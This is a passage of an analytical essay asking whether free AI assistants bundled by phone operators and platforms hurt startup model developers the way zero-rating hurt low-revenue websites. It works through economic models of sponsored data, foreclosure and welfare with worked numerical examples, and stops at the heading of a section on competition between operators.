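# Free AI bundles and startup model developers: how far the comparison with zero-rating holds

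## Zero-rating, AI bundles and the argument that joins them

Zero-rating is a practice in which internet access providers, mainly mobile operators, do not charge for the data that certain apps or websites use, while all other data still counts against the customer's allowance. *Zero-rating* (Somogyi, 2017) cites a 2014 study of 180 mobile carriers with 2.4 billion customers in total, in which 49 percent of the carriers practised some form of zero-rating. The practice is controversial because it departs from net neutrality, the principle that access providers should treat all internet traffic alike, and because economic models suggest that it often helps online companies that already earn well at the expense of those that do not.

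Phone companies, messaging apps, and makers of phones and office software now do something similar with artificial intelligence, giving their customers an AI model or assistant at no separate charge. A startup that trains and sells its own model then has to compete with a price of zero, so one might expect it to lose for the same reason that a small website lost under zero-rating.

### Data caps and what zero-rating changes

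Zero-rating only makes sense where data costs the user something, because a truly unlimited plan has no charge to waive. *Zero Rating* (Stallman and Adams, 2016), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, describes the usual ways of charging. A customer may pay for each unit of data or buy a fixed allowance in advance. Many plans instead set a monthly cap, beyond which the customer pays a fee, gets a slower connection or loses access. Operators defend such pricing as a way to recover network costs from the heaviest users, while critics say it creates an artificial scarcity in which people ration their time online.

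Suppose a plan includes 10 gigabytes a month and charges $5 for each further gigabyte, and two video services each use one gigabyte an hour. At first, the same data charges apply to both. If the operator then zero-rates one service, watching it uses none of the allowance and is never charged for data, while an hour of the other still uses a tenth of the allowance, or costs $5 once the allowance has run out. Neither service has changed its price or quality. The size of this penalty depends on local data prices, and in some places it is tiny. Indians use an average of 21 gigabytes a month at 9.2 cents a gigabyte, according to Khaleej Times (2025), or less than $2 for the whole month.

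Schemes differ in which content providers (the companies whose websites, apps or videos users access over the network) can join, and on what terms. T-Mobile US opened its Binge On scheme to any video service that met its technical requirements, at no charge, and more than 100 joined. AT&T zero-rated its own DirecTV app but asked other video companies to pay for the same treatment. Arrangements in which the content provider pays are called sponsored data. Somogyi recounts that the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, found in January 2017 that AT&T's charges to outsiders far exceeded its costs, although the regulator's next chairman declared within weeks that the findings would have no effect. Techdirt's *AT&T Tells FCC That Giving Its Own Content An Unfair Market Advantage* objects that a large company can afford such a charge far more easily than a startup or a non-profit.

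In the economic models, the companies on the losing side are "low-income" content providers. The term, which is easy to misread, refers to revenue per unit of traffic, not to the income of users. Bayat, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-Rating and Net Neutrality*, give the example of a provider that makes $10 a month from a user who consumes 10 gigabytes, or $1 per gigabyte. By the same measure, a large video service that makes $10 from 100 gigabytes earns only 10 cents per gigabyte, and a tiny text-based publisher may earn much more per gigabyte than either.

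The measure is useful because sponsorship is priced in the same unit. If an operator charges sponsors 50 cents a gigabyte, the provider earning $1 keeps half of its revenue, and the provider earning 10 cents loses 40 cents on every gigabyte it sponsors. Bayat and colleagues assume that startups usually earn less per gigabyte because they are smaller and less popular. That assumption is plausible for websites.

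### What a model developer sells, and what it needs from others

A model developer is a company that trains its own general AI model. It typically sells the model in two forms. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses OpenAI as an example. Consumers use ChatGPT, an application with free and paid tiers. Other companies pay for direct access to the underlying GPT models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Many of these customers are application developers, which build products on someone else's model and train no general model of their own.

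Each answer from an AI model costs the supplier money. Sending one more copy of a web page costs its publisher almost nothing, but a model has to compute every reply afresh, a fragment of a word at a time, on specialised chips that somebody must buy or rent and power. This work is called inference, as distinct from the training that produced the model, and its cost grows with use, so a user who pays nothing is a continuing expense. The price developers can charge per fragment has been falling, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that Anthropic comes out ahead only if usage grows faster than prices drop.

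Developers usually depend on other companies for compute, the specialised computing power used for training and inference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, calculates that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also one of OpenAI's investors. Anthropic has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, by the count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The three largest cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each design chips and also offer their own models, so a developer that rents from them is buying from its competitors.

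The other is a route to users. People can find an assistant on the web, install it and pay for it, but many first encounter one in a product they already use. Srinivasan (2026), writing on competition law, notes that companies are building assistants into phones, browsers and operating systems, where users can start them with a button press or a spoken phrase. Whoever owns the phone network, the messaging app or the operating system decides which assistant appears there. Here, "platform" means any company that controls compute or a route to users.

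### Four kinds of free AI bundle

An AI bundle is an AI model or assistant that comes at no separate charge with another product. The cases fall into four kinds, according to what the other product is:

- A subscription given with a phone plan. In November 2025 Google began giving its $400 Gemini AI Pro subscription free for 18 months to the 500 million customers of the Indian operator Reliance Jio, as Khaleej Times reported.
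- A platform's assistant in its own messaging app. Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp.
- An assistant built into software that people already have. Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and its office programs.
- A cloud company's own models, sold beside its compute. Amazon offers its Nova models to the same cloud customers who can buy Anthropic's Claude there.

A phone operator usually has no leading model of its own and picks a partner, which can be a startup. The AI search company Perplexity has been especially active in such deals. CCS Insight's *Operators Jump on the Premium Generative AI Bandwagon* lists Deutsche Telekom among the operators that bundled Perplexity's paid tier, free for up to 12 months, and in India Perplexity teamed up with Airtel, Jio's main rival. In messaging apps and office software, by contrast, the platform normally favours its own AI. Brazil's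 competition authority is examining whether WhatsApp's near-universal use there makes Meta a gatekeeper for AI services, according to MLex's *WhatsApp’s reach shapes Brazil-specific antitrust test for AI competition*. Apple is a partial exception, since it brought in OpenAI's ChatGPT to work with Siri.

Cloud models are generally not free, since customers pay for what they use. The cloud company's advantages are that it can sell a model through an account the customer already has and that it supplies computing, a rival's largest cost. Cloud models belong in the comparison because controlling an input a startup needs could hurt it as much as controlling its route to users.

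Some free AI offers are not bundles. OpenAI gave Indian users a year of its low-cost ChatGPT Go plan without tying it to any operator, according to the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*. A few operators zero-rate AI in the literal sense. The Kyrgyz operator O! says it has not charged for data used by ChatGPT on any of its plans since 25 May 2023. This waives the price of the data, whereas an ordinary AI bundle waives the price of the AI service. In Indonesia, Telkomsel sells a package for about $3 that combines a ChatGPT Go subscription with data reserved for the ChatGPT app, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia*.

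### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting startup model developers to lose can be put like this:

1. Zero-rating hurts low-income content providers.
2. It does so because users face an extra price for whatever the access provider has not favoured, and only rich providers can pay to remove it.
3. AI bundles have the same features.
4. So startup model developers lose in the same way.

The steps of the argument come from different writers. For step 1, Bayat and colleagues find that when an operator may zero-rate, low-income providers "often" lose and high-income providers often gain. Advocates of net neutrality had already made the same point informally, arguing that new entrants cannot afford to have their content zero-rated. *Zero-rating of Content and its Effect on the Quality of Service* (2017) presents their view and their opponents' reply that free services bring more people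 online in countries where few are connected.

The comparison depends most on step 2, which explains why small websites lost. If the cause had been peculiar to mobile networks, we could not conclude anything about AI from it.

When step 3 is applied to AI bundles, the platform replaces the access provider, the model developer replaces the content provider, and the subscription that a user must pay for a rival assistant replaces the data charge. Gogia, an analyst quoted in Analytics India Magazine, describes a similar situation. He calls telecom companies "digital power brokers" and says that once Jio's customers default to Gemini and Airtel's to Perplexity, "the illusion of discovery disappears". But he is talking about defaults and user choice, and doesn't discuss which developers could afford to buy the default position.

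A different argument also supports the conclusion. *India's Telecom-AI Bundles* (2025), an opinion piece from the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, argues that an exclusive deal between one AI provider and an operator with millions of subscribers makes it "nearly impossible for rivals to catch up". Its reasons are that a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that the favoured company gains access to large amounts of data. India's competition authority had already identified access to data, along with cloud costs and talent, as a barrier for AI startups. Neither of the law firm's reasons involves an extra price on rivals, so Step 4 could be true even if the comparison with zero-rating fails.

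The four steps also depend on an unstated premise, that startup model developers are "low-income" in the technical sense. Some are plainly not poor in the ordinary sense. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's account. In a 2025 analysis of business spending on model APIs that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic held 40 percent and OpenAI 27 percent, both ahead of Google at 21. A young developer with few paying customers and a large inference bill is a much better match for the startup in the economic models. Whether the steps hold for each kind of bundle still needs to be tested, assumption by assumption.

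Much of the writing that connects net neutrality with AI instead compares the model developer to an internet access provider. Ramzanali and Rajan want model developers to treat application companies even-handedly. Their main case is Windsurf, a coding startup that lost its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it, while Anthropic was selling a competing coding tool. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) also argues for a rule against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. *Generative AI* (2026), by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, likens AI services to access providers because they increasingly determine which websites and services people reach. Anthropic can be the gatekeeper in one dispute and the dependent party in another, so a remedy that protects Windsurf from Anthropic does not protect Anthropic,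 or a smaller developer, from a company that gives its own assistant away.

### Rivals, users and total welfare

Even if startups lose, users and society as a whole may not be worse off. Consumer surplus is what users gain beyond what they pay, and total welfare is consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms. Debates over zero-rating often treat the effects on startups, users and society as one question, but a small invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

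Suppose a startup charges $5 a month for an assistant that costs $3 a month to run, and a platform starts giving away an equally good one with the same running cost. For each customer who switches, the startup loses $2 of profit, the user saves $5 and the platform spends $3, so total welfare doesn't change. People who never paid for the startup's assistant may also take the free one, which doesn't affect the startup's loss but can raise or lower total welfare. Someone who values an assistant at $4 a month would not buy one at $5 but will take a free one, and since it costs $3 to run, total welfare rises by $1. Someone who values it at only $1 will also take it, and total welfare falls by $2 because the assistant costs more to run than it is worth to them.

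The example doesn't consider what happens later. If the startup closes and the platform then starts charging $8, or stops improving its assistant, today's users may end up worse off than if they had kept paying $5. An analyst at Counterpoint Research told the BBC that the plan in India was to get people "hooked on to generative AI before asking them to pay for it". Introductory offers are also common in competitive markets, so such a plan does not prove harm. Any harm depends on whether a rival is still operating when the free period ends.

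Users can also lose something when a service is free. The Internet Society's *When “Free” Comes With Strings Attached* points out that people on small data plans often cannot switch from a zero-rated service because they have no data left to use another. With AI bundles, the more common worry is that users give up personal data instead of money.

The zero-rating literature does not answer all of these questions at once. Bayat and colleagues measure content providers' earnings and market concentration, but do not calculate users' welfare. Somogyi does, using a model of a single operator with limited capacity. In this model, zero-rating raises both consumer surplus and total welfare when the favoured content is attractive enough. When the content is less attractive, the extra traffic can congest the network and lower both, even though the operator profits from zero-rating.

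## Why a provider that earns little per user can lose from zero-rating

In the model of Bayat and colleagues, content providers decide whether to pay for their users' data, and some users then switch to providers whose data is free. A provider that does not pay loses those users, whatever it earns per user. A provider that earns little per user either cannot afford to pay or keeps so little after the data charge that paying hardly helps.

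### The parts of the model

The model has users, operators and content providers. A provider "joins" if it agrees with an operator to pay for the data that its users consume, and otherwise "stays out". Five quantities determine what happens:

- q is the provider's revenue per unit of traffic.
- p is the price of a unit of data. The user pays it if the provider stays out, and the provider pays it if it joins. Operators may offer providers a discount, but the main results assume none.
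- α is the share of users who follow the free offer. If any provider has joined, these users choose only among the free options. Everyone else ignores zero-rating.
- c is the usage factor, the amount of data people use when they pay for it, as a fraction of what they use when it is free. If c is 0.5, free data doubles use.
- The baseline shares are the fractions of users who would choose each provider, several of them or none if nobody zero-rated. Followers divide themselves among the free options in proportion to these shares.

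Let X be the fraction of the market that uses a provider. If the provider stays out, each user consumes c units and each unit earns q, so its payoff is c·q·X. If it joins at the full data price p, each user consumes a full unit, but the provider pays the operator p for that unit, so its payoff is (q − p)·X. Joining also raises X, because it attracts followers.

Free data raises use per person equally for every provider, but the charge p takes a larger fraction of a low earner's revenue.

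The paper then looks for an equilibrium, a set of decisions in which no provider or operator could do better by changing only its own. Zero-rating needs the consent of both sides, so a provider cannot join if the operator refuses.

### A worked example

This example uses the values of the paper's benchmark case but has one network instead of two, so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. One provider, the low earner, has q = 0.4, and the other, the high earner, has q = 1.0. Both α and c are 0.5. The two providers are equally popular, with 40 percent of people using only the low earner, 40 percent only the high earner, 10 percent both and 10 percent neither.

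Without zero-rating, each provider reaches half of the market. The low earner's payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the high earner's is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If only the high earner joins, all the followers, who are half of the market, choose it exclusively. The other half still split evenly between the two providers, so the high earner has 75 percent of the market and the low earner has 25 percent.

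If both providers join, the followers split 4:4:1 among three free options (the low earner, the high earner, or both). Each provider ends up with about 52.8 percent of the market, slightly more than its original half, because followers who used neither provider now use a free one.

The payoffs in the table are these numbers of users multiplied by what each user brings in. The last column is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration equal to the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms.

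| Data price p | Who joins | Low earner's payoff | High earner's payoff | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, zero-rating banned | Nobody | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Both | 0.158 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | Both | 0.079 | 0.396 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Both | 0.053 | 0.369 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | High earner only | 0.050 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | Nobody | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.1, both providers gain because the extra use is worth more to each of them than the data costs. But the low earner gains less, so the gap between their payoffs grows from 0.15 to about 0.32.

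At a price of 0.25, the low earner joins and is worse off than under a ban. It keeps only 0.15 on each unit, and because its rival has joined too, it gains almost no new users to make up for the lower margin. Its payoff falls below the original 0.10 once the price passes about 0.21.

At a price of 0.5 per unit, the low earner would lose money on every unit of data, so it stays out and loses half of its users. The high earner joins and pays half of its revenue to the operator, but it still keeps 50 percent more than it earned before, because it has 50 percent more users and each of them consumes twice as much.

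Above a data price of about 0.67, even the high earner does better by staying out of zero-rating, so no provider joins and the market is the same as under a ban. The low earner therefore does best when data is cheap, is unaffected when data is very expensive, and loses at prices in between.

### Zero-rating pressure

At a price of 0.3, the low earner joins only because its rival does. If the high earner stayed out, the low earner would make 0.10 by also staying out and 0.075 by joining. Once the high earner joins, the low earner makes 0.050 by staying out and 0.053 by joining. Bayat and colleagues call this "zero-rating pressure": a provider joins only to avoid losing customers to a competitor that has joined. In the example, this happens at prices between about 0.27 and 0.31.

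The high earner can also face pressure to join zero-rating. In the paper's two-network version, the low earner sometimes joins on the cheaper network, and the high earner responds by joining on the more expensive one as well.

The paper compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it. The comparison is exact when the providers are equal. Suppose both earn 1.0 per unit and data costs 0.6. If neither joins, each makes 0.25. If only one joins, it makes 0.30 and the other makes 0.125. If both join, each makes 0.21. Each provider does better by joining whatever the other does, so both join and both end up worse off than if neither had joined. The operator's revenue from the pair rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

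When one provider earns much more per user than the other, usually only the low earner loses this way. The high earner makes more than it would under a ban at every price in the table where at least one provider joins.

With c at 0.8, so that free data increases use by only a quarter, Bayat and colleagues found a few price combinations with no equilibrium, meaning the decisions never settle. The high earner joins, which leads the low earner to join. The high earner then does better by leaving, the low earner leaves as well, and the high earner has reason to join again.

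### Two theorems

According to one theorem, a provider that earns little per user always ends up with less than it would under a ban on zero-rating if it joins on no network while a higher earner joins on at least one. This assumes that all the other providers do what they would have done anyway. The higher earner gains or breaks even.

Once another provider has joined, a provider that stays out keeps only the users who ignore zero-rating, a fraction 1 − α of its original number. Its revenue per user stays the same, so its payoff falls by the fraction α. In the example, where α is 0.5, the low earner's payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and with α at 0.8 it would fall to 0.02. The high earner would not have joined if joining had made it worse off.

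The other theorem is about concentration. Bayat and colleagues state that if providers with higher revenue per unit also have larger baseline shares, allowing zero-rating never lowers the Herfindahl index, whichever equilibrium results. They argue that a low earner never joins where a higher earner stays out, so for any pair, both join, neither does, or only the higher earner does. In the first two cases the index stays the same, because the providers' shares relative to each other don't change. In the third, the larger provider gains share and the index rises. In the example it rises from 0.50 to 0.625, and they note that US competition authorities generally look closely at increases of more than 0.01.

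To show that a low earner never joins alone, Bayat and colleagues compare two providers that differ only in revenue. But the theorem also covers providers of very different sizes, for which the claim can fail. Suppose that 5 percent of people use only a small provider, 80 percent only a large one, 5 percent both and 10 percent neither. The small provider earns 0.9 per unit, the large one earns 1.0, and data costs 0.8, with α and c still at 0.5.

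Joining alone raises the small provider's payoff from 0.045 to 0.055. The large provider would then get 0.21 by staying out and 0.18 by joining. It stays out because joining would mean paying for the data its many existing users consume. The small provider ends up with more users than its rival, and the Herfindahl index falls from 0.81 to 0.51.

The case is extreme because it needs two providers with nearly equal revenue per unit and followers who will take anything free, however obscure. But it shows that being small and earning little per unit have different effects. A provider with low revenue per unit can't afford sponsorship, while a small user base makes sponsorship attractive because the provider pays for few existing users and can win many new ones. The paper's simulations show a milder version of this, in which zero-rating can make the market less concentrated when the high earner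 starts with the smaller share.

### Does the low earner usually lose?

According to the abstract, low-income providers "often lose", but in one of the paper's tables the low earner's average payoff goes up in eight of nine cases. Its market share goes down in all nine, while the high earner's payoff and market share go up in all nine. Each case averages the two-network model's results over 121 combinations of data prices, with each network's price going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The cases differ in their assumptions about the usage factor, the share of followers and the baseline shares, which are changed one at a time. The table is clearest in the longer journal version, *Big Winners and Small Losers of Zero-rating* (Bayat, Ma and colleagues, 2022).

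The low earner can lose at many prices and still gain on average, because its gains at low prices are large. In the single-network example, it gains at three of the eleven prices from 0 to 1, loses at four and is unaffected at four. The gains nearly cancel the losses, and its average payoff is 0.098, against 0.10 under a ban. In the published table, the average falls only when c is 0.8, where free data brings so little extra use that it seldom covers the charge.

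Two features of the model probably make the average too favorable to low earners. The usage factor is the same at every price, so people double their use when somebody waives a charge of 0.1, just as they do for a charge of 0.9. A small charge presumably deters less use than a large one, and the low earner's gains are all at small charges. The average also includes a price of zero, which represents an unlimited plan on which every provider is zero-rated. In the example, the low earner's largest gain, from 0.10 to 0.21, comes at this price, even though there is no charge to waive. Without it, the low earner's average drops to 0.087.

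An average over all prices also gives the same weight to prices that operators might never charge, so it is not a forecast. The fall in market share is better supported, because it happens under every set of assumptions tested in the paper. More revenue from a shrinking share of a growing market may be good enough for a startup with no plans to overtake its rival, but it is a bad sign for one that needs scale to survive.

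When Bayat and colleagues let operators choose what to charge providers for sponsored data, some charged less than users pay. For example, an operator that charged users the maximum price of 1.0, and competed with one whose data was free, charged providers half that. The discounts drew in more providers, but the provider that earned less per user still tended to lose and the one that earned more tended to gain.

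### What the model leaves out

The parameters are invented. Bayat and colleagues say that real market data is confidential, so they tried a range of values to see whether the pattern changed. The value of 0.5 for c has some support from a South African study they cite, in which 90 percent of users consumed twice as much data when they were not paying by volume. They give no similar evidence for α, the share of users who follow the free offer, although it determines how much a provider loses by staying out.

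The model also assumes that followers react drastically. Someone who uses both Netflix and HBO on a limited plan drops Netflix entirely when HBO becomes free, and watches more HBO instead. The paper's defence is that the model works best for providers with similar content, such as two video services. It would fit badly where people want one particular service or use two for different purposes. Even small changes to the rule change the results. In the journal version, using no provider also counts as a free option, so some followers can choose nothing at all. In the example, the high earner would then reach 65 percent of the market by joining alone, instead of 75 percent, and no provider would join above a price of about 0.62.

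The paper assumes that the low earner is a startup, and its results cannot support that assumption. If the startup were the high earner, the same equations would show zero-rating helping it. The paper also interprets a rising Herfindahl index as a sign that startups would not survive, but no company in the model closes, enters the market, raises money or improves its product.

The paper concludes that zero-rating should not be allowed. This goes further than its analysis supports, because it leaves to future work the gains to users, who stop paying for data. Its model also omits congestion, and in Somogyi's model free data can leave users worse off because of congestion.

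### Other models of sponsored data

The finding that sponsorship favours richer providers also holds in other models. In *Sponsoring mobile data*, Joe-Wong, Ha and Chiang (2015) modelled providers that choose how much of their content to sponsor, whereas Bayat and colleagues let them choose only whether to sponsor. Sponsorship disproportionately helped providers that were less constrained by cost, so inequality among providers grew. Joe-Wong, Sen and Ha (2018) reached the same conclusion in *Sponsoring Mobile Data* and illustrated it with simulations based on data from a commercial pricing trial.

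Both papers also include users, with quite different results. Users gained more than providers, and the users most sensitive to cost gained the most, so differences between users shrank while those between providers grew. Users, providers and the operator could all gain. The gap between providers can therefore widen without the provider at the bottom losing, just as both providers gain in the example at a price of 0.1.

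A provider can also earn less than a competitor with worse service if the competitor sponsors its users' data. *Zero-rating of Content and its Effect on the Quality of Service*, by Hanawal, Malik and Hayel, finds this in a model where users choose the provider with the lowest sum of waiting time and data charge. Waiting time is the paper's measure of quality, and it rises as a provider approaches its capacity.

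Invented numbers in the paper's formula illustrate this. Ten requests arrive per unit of time, and the data charge is 0.8 per request. The worse provider can handle 7 requests and earns 3 on each, while the better one can handle 9 and earns 2 on each. Without sponsorship they receive 4 and 6 requests, so each earns 12. If the worse provider pays the data charge for its users, it receives 6 requests and earns 13.2 after paying the operator, while the better one receives 4 and earns 8. If the better provider also paid the charge, it would receive 6 requests again but earn only 7.2, so it doesn't. The average wait roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.68. Users are still slightly better off in the model, because their waiting time and data charge together fall from 1.13 to 1.00. The paper concludes that regulating the data price could prevent both the unfair division of revenue and the longer waits.

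Providers that earn a lot per user may not keep their gains either. Bayat and colleagues take the data price as given, but an operator could set it with sponsorship in mind, as the competing operators do in *Sponsored data with ISP competition* (2019). In that model, operators first set the price of sponsorship, then providers decide whether to pay it, and finally users choose an operator and how much data to consume from each provider.

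Suppose the operator in the single-network example charges just under 0.67, the highest price at which the high earner will still join. The high earner then makes 0.25, the same as under a ban, and the low earner makes 0.05. The operator takes in 0.58, more than it could at any other price, even though it has no content of its own to favour.

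## When an access provider favours its own content: rivals, users and total welfare

An access provider that sells its own content can gain from zero-rating even without sponsorship fees, because free data for its own service makes a rival's service relatively more expensive. The usual worry is foreclosure, which is conduct that denies rivals the customers or inputs they need to compete. But a rival's loss does not necessarily lower total welfare, as the example of the startup with the $5 assistant showed.

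In *Zero-Rating and Vertical Content Foreclosure*, Jeitschko, Kim and Yankelevich (2019) conclude from a model that total welfare rises when an operator owns content and zero-rates it, even though the rival content provider may earn less.

### One operator, two services

The model has a single operator and two content providers, one of which offers a better service. Users pay the operator a connection fee and a charge per unit of data, and they pay each provider for its content. The operator moves first, then the providers set their prices, and then users decide how much of each service to use.

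The services differ in quality, α, which is 1 for the weaker service and between 1 and 2 for the stronger. Their substitutability, γ, is 0 if using one doesn't reduce the appeal of the other, and rises as they become more alike.

All users are identical, so the operator can set the connection fee equal to what the connection is worth to them. This leaves users with no surplus in any version of the model. It also gives the operator a reason to keep content cheap, because cheap content makes the connection worth more.

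### Two markups on the same service

The welfare gain comes mainly from removing a double markup, which economists call double marginalisation. It arises when two firms each add a margin to the price of what the user experiences as one product. When either firm raises its price, it considers its own lost sales but ignores the profit the other firm loses. The combined price ends up higher than the price that would maximise the two firms' joint profit.

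When two services are unrelated and of equal quality (α = 1 and γ = 0), a user's consumption of each is 1 minus its total price per unit. In the model, the operator sets a data charge of 1/3 and the provider adds a content price of 1/3, so the user pays 2/3 per unit and consumes 1/3 of a unit. If the operator zero-rates the service, the provider raises its price to 1/2, but the user's total price falls to 1/2 per unit and consumption rises to 1/2 of a unit.

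The value created per service, which is what the user would have been willing to pay for the amount consumed, rises from 0.278 to 0.375. The provider's profit more than doubles, from 0.111 to 0.25. But the operator's income falls from 0.167 to 0.125, because the higher connection fee doesn't make up for the lost data charge. The operator would therefore not zero-rate the service without a payment from the provider. Since the provider gains 0.139 and the operator loses only 0.042, a sponsorship fee between those two amounts would leave both better off.

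### Who gets free data

If providers cannot pay, the operator zero-rates at most the weaker service, and only if the two services are close enough substitutes. When the stronger service is twice as good, this requires a γ above about 0.24, and above about 0.65 the weaker service may lose all its users. The operator keeps the data charge on the better service because users will pay more to use it. When the services are less alike, each has its own demand, and the operator earns more by charging for data on both.

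If content providers can pay for zero-rating, the operator zero-rates both. It makes each provider a take-it-or-leave-it offer and collects most of the gain from removing the double markup. The stronger provider always pays. When the services are close substitutes, the weaker one gains so little from having both zero-rated that the operator has to pay it to join.

An operator that may buy one of the content providers generally prefers the stronger one. After the purchase, it zero-rates its own service. If the rival cannot pay for zero-rating, the operator keeps charging users for data on the rival's service, even though the rival would like to be zero-rated too. The charge brings in revenue and leads some of the rival's users to switch to the operator's service. If payments are possible, the operator may zero-rate the rival for a fee.

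The table shows the model's results for α = 2 and γ = 0.3. Total welfare equals the sum of profits because users' surplus is always zero.

| Situation | Weaker provider | Stronger provider | Operator | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zero-rating | 0.026 | 0.570 | 0.789 | 1.385 |
| Separate firms, no payments: weaker service zero-rated | 0.157 | 0.428 | 0.795 | 1.381 |
| Separate firms, payments: both zero-rated | 0.081 | 0.428 | 1.171 | 1.680 |
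| Operator owns stronger provider, no payments: own service zero-rated | 0.082 | owned | 1.564 | 1.646 |
| Operator owns stronger provider, payments: both zero-rated | 0.082 | owned | 1.598 | 1.680 |

When payments are impossible and the operator buys the stronger provider, the weaker provider's profit falls by almost half, from 0.157 to 0.082, while total welfare rises by 19 percent. By contrast, zero-rating only the weaker service multiplies its profit by six and slightly lowers total welfare compared with a ban, because the operator raises the data charge on the better service from 0.44 to 0.56.

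When the operator owns the better service, the weaker provider earns three times as much as it does under a ban, but less than when the firms are separate and it alone has free data. Under a ban, the operator sets a single data charge for both services, which is high because users want the better one so much. When the operator owns the better service and gives away the data for it, it charges only 0.13 for the rival's data.

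In practice an operator might not cut its data price. If the charge on the rival stayed at 0.44, the rival's profit would drop to 0.019, 28 percent less than under a ban, and total welfare would still be 12 percent higher than under a ban. This case is closer to the Bayat model, which takes the data price as given.

### An error in the ownership results

The last two rows of the table differ from the published results because the table counts the revenue from the operator's own content only once. Jeitschko and colleagues' formulas count it twice, first in the connection fee and again as content sales. Under their formulas, when the two services are equal and unrelated, a user pays 0.625 for the operator's service but gets only 0.375 of value from it, which nobody would do.

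At least at these values, welfare is still higher when the operator owns content and zero-rates it than when nobody may zero-rate. This main finding holds, but three others do not. One of the three is Jeitschko and colleagues' finding that ownership raises welfare even above the level reached when separate firms zero-rate everything. When the revenue is counted once, welfare is the same in both cases because content prices are the same.

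They also find that an operator that owns content will refuse to zero-rate a close substitute even for a fee. With the correction, the operator always does better by accepting the fee. Zero-rating the rival creates extra value, and a take-it-or-leave-it fee lets the operator keep that value. In this model, then, an operator leaves its rival at a disadvantage only when it can't charge the rival for zero-rating. Real operators don't know exactly what a rival would pay, so refusals may be more common in practice.

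Finally, the authors suggest that regulators could limit the damage to rivals by forbidding a merged operator to raise its sponsorship fee. In their formulas, the fee about doubles after the merger, from 0.042 to 0.086. When the fee is counted correctly, it stays at about 0.04, so there would be little increase for the rule to prevent.

### When free data lowers welfare

Jeitschko and colleagues leave out congestion and suspect that including it would reduce the gains, since zero-rating makes people use more data. Congestion is central to Somogyi's *The Economics of Zero-rating and Net Neutrality* (2017). In his model, the operator has just enough capacity for every user to reach the data cap. Once any video is zero-rated, all users consume as much as they have time for, and the network can serve only some of them. Users are in a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains by holding back alone.

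Suppose the cap is 6 gigabytes, people have time for 10, and they would ideally use a fifth of their data on video. Without zero-rating, they use 1.2 gigabytes on video and 4.8 on everything else. If video is free, they use the whole cap on other content and add 4 gigabytes of video that they care little about. The network can then serve only 60 percent of users, and the total value to users falls by about 9 percent.

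If people would ideally spend half of their data on video, they use 5 gigabytes of video and 5 gigabytes of other content when video is free. The 60 percent who get service gain exactly enough from the extra use to offset what the others lose. Somogyi counts this as a gain for consumers, because people who get no service don't pay the subscription fee. That is a weak basis for calling zero-rating good for consumers, since 40 percent of them have lost their connection. Total welfare can also rise because an exclusive deal moves viewers to the video company that earns more per viewer.

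The dividing line between harm and benefit is the ideal share of video, 40 percent in this example. Below it, Somogyi finds that total welfare falls if the competing video companies earn similar amounts. Somogyi wrote in the first draft's summary that zero-rating unattractive content harms consumers, but in a version from the following month wrote only that it "may decrease social welfare". The operator's incentives don't prevent the harm, because less attractive video services gain more from free data and will pay more for it.

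Gautier and Somogyi (2020), in *Prioritization vs zero-rating*, find that zero-rating reduces welfare without adding any traffic. In their model, each user consumes a fixed amount from one of two content providers, and most prefer the stronger one. The operator zero-rates the weaker provider so that it can charge more to users who prefer the stronger one.

For example, suppose 60 percent of users choose the stronger provider when both cost the same. With one set of values that fits the model, the operator then charges users of the weaker provider 0.05 less and users of the stronger 0.05 more. Zero-rating here raises the weaker provider's share from 40 to 45 percent, because five percent of users switch to the service they like less. The operator gains 0.005 per user, but users lose 0.0075 on average, so total welfare falls by 0.0025.

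The loss is small, but it follows from the assumption that total use is fixed. Zero-rating therefore can't create value by encouraging more use, and only moves people away from what they prefer. When Gautier and Somogyi let people use more of a service whose data is free, the operator may favour the stronger provider instead, if the extra traffic earns enough from advertising.

### Sponsorship as information

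Jullien and Sand-Zantman (2016), whose work the French operator Orange helped to fund, make a more favourable argument in *Internet Regulation, Two-Sided Pricing, and Sponsored Data*. Many websites are free, so they can't attract more visitors by lowering their price, and users don't know how much a visit is worth to a website. Sponsoring the data lets the website encourage visits that are worth a lot to it.

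Suppose that carrying a unit of traffic costs 1, and that one website earns 1.5 from it and another earns 0.4. The best charge to users is the cost minus the website's earnings, which is 0.6 for the second website and negative for the first, so the first website's data should be free to users. If the operator lets websites choose whether to sponsor their traffic, the first will do so and the second will leave users to pay. A single charge to all websites can't achieve this, because a high charge would drive out the second website and a low one would leave the first with money that the operator wants.

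The operator still charges websites too much, because they have no other way to reach its users. In the model, capping this charge at the cost of carrying the data always raises welfare, while banning sponsorship lowers it if content is valuable enough. In the published version, Jullien and Sand-Zantman (2018) conclude that the effect depends on how much content the scheme covers and how valuable it is, and that sponsorship makes operators less inclined to exclude low-value content.

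This is the opposite of what happens to the low earner in the Bayat model. The results differ because Jullien and Sand-Zantman assume that users visit every website, so free data for one takes no visitors from another. We can therefore infer little from their result about two video services or two AI assistants that compete for the same users.

### Competition between operators

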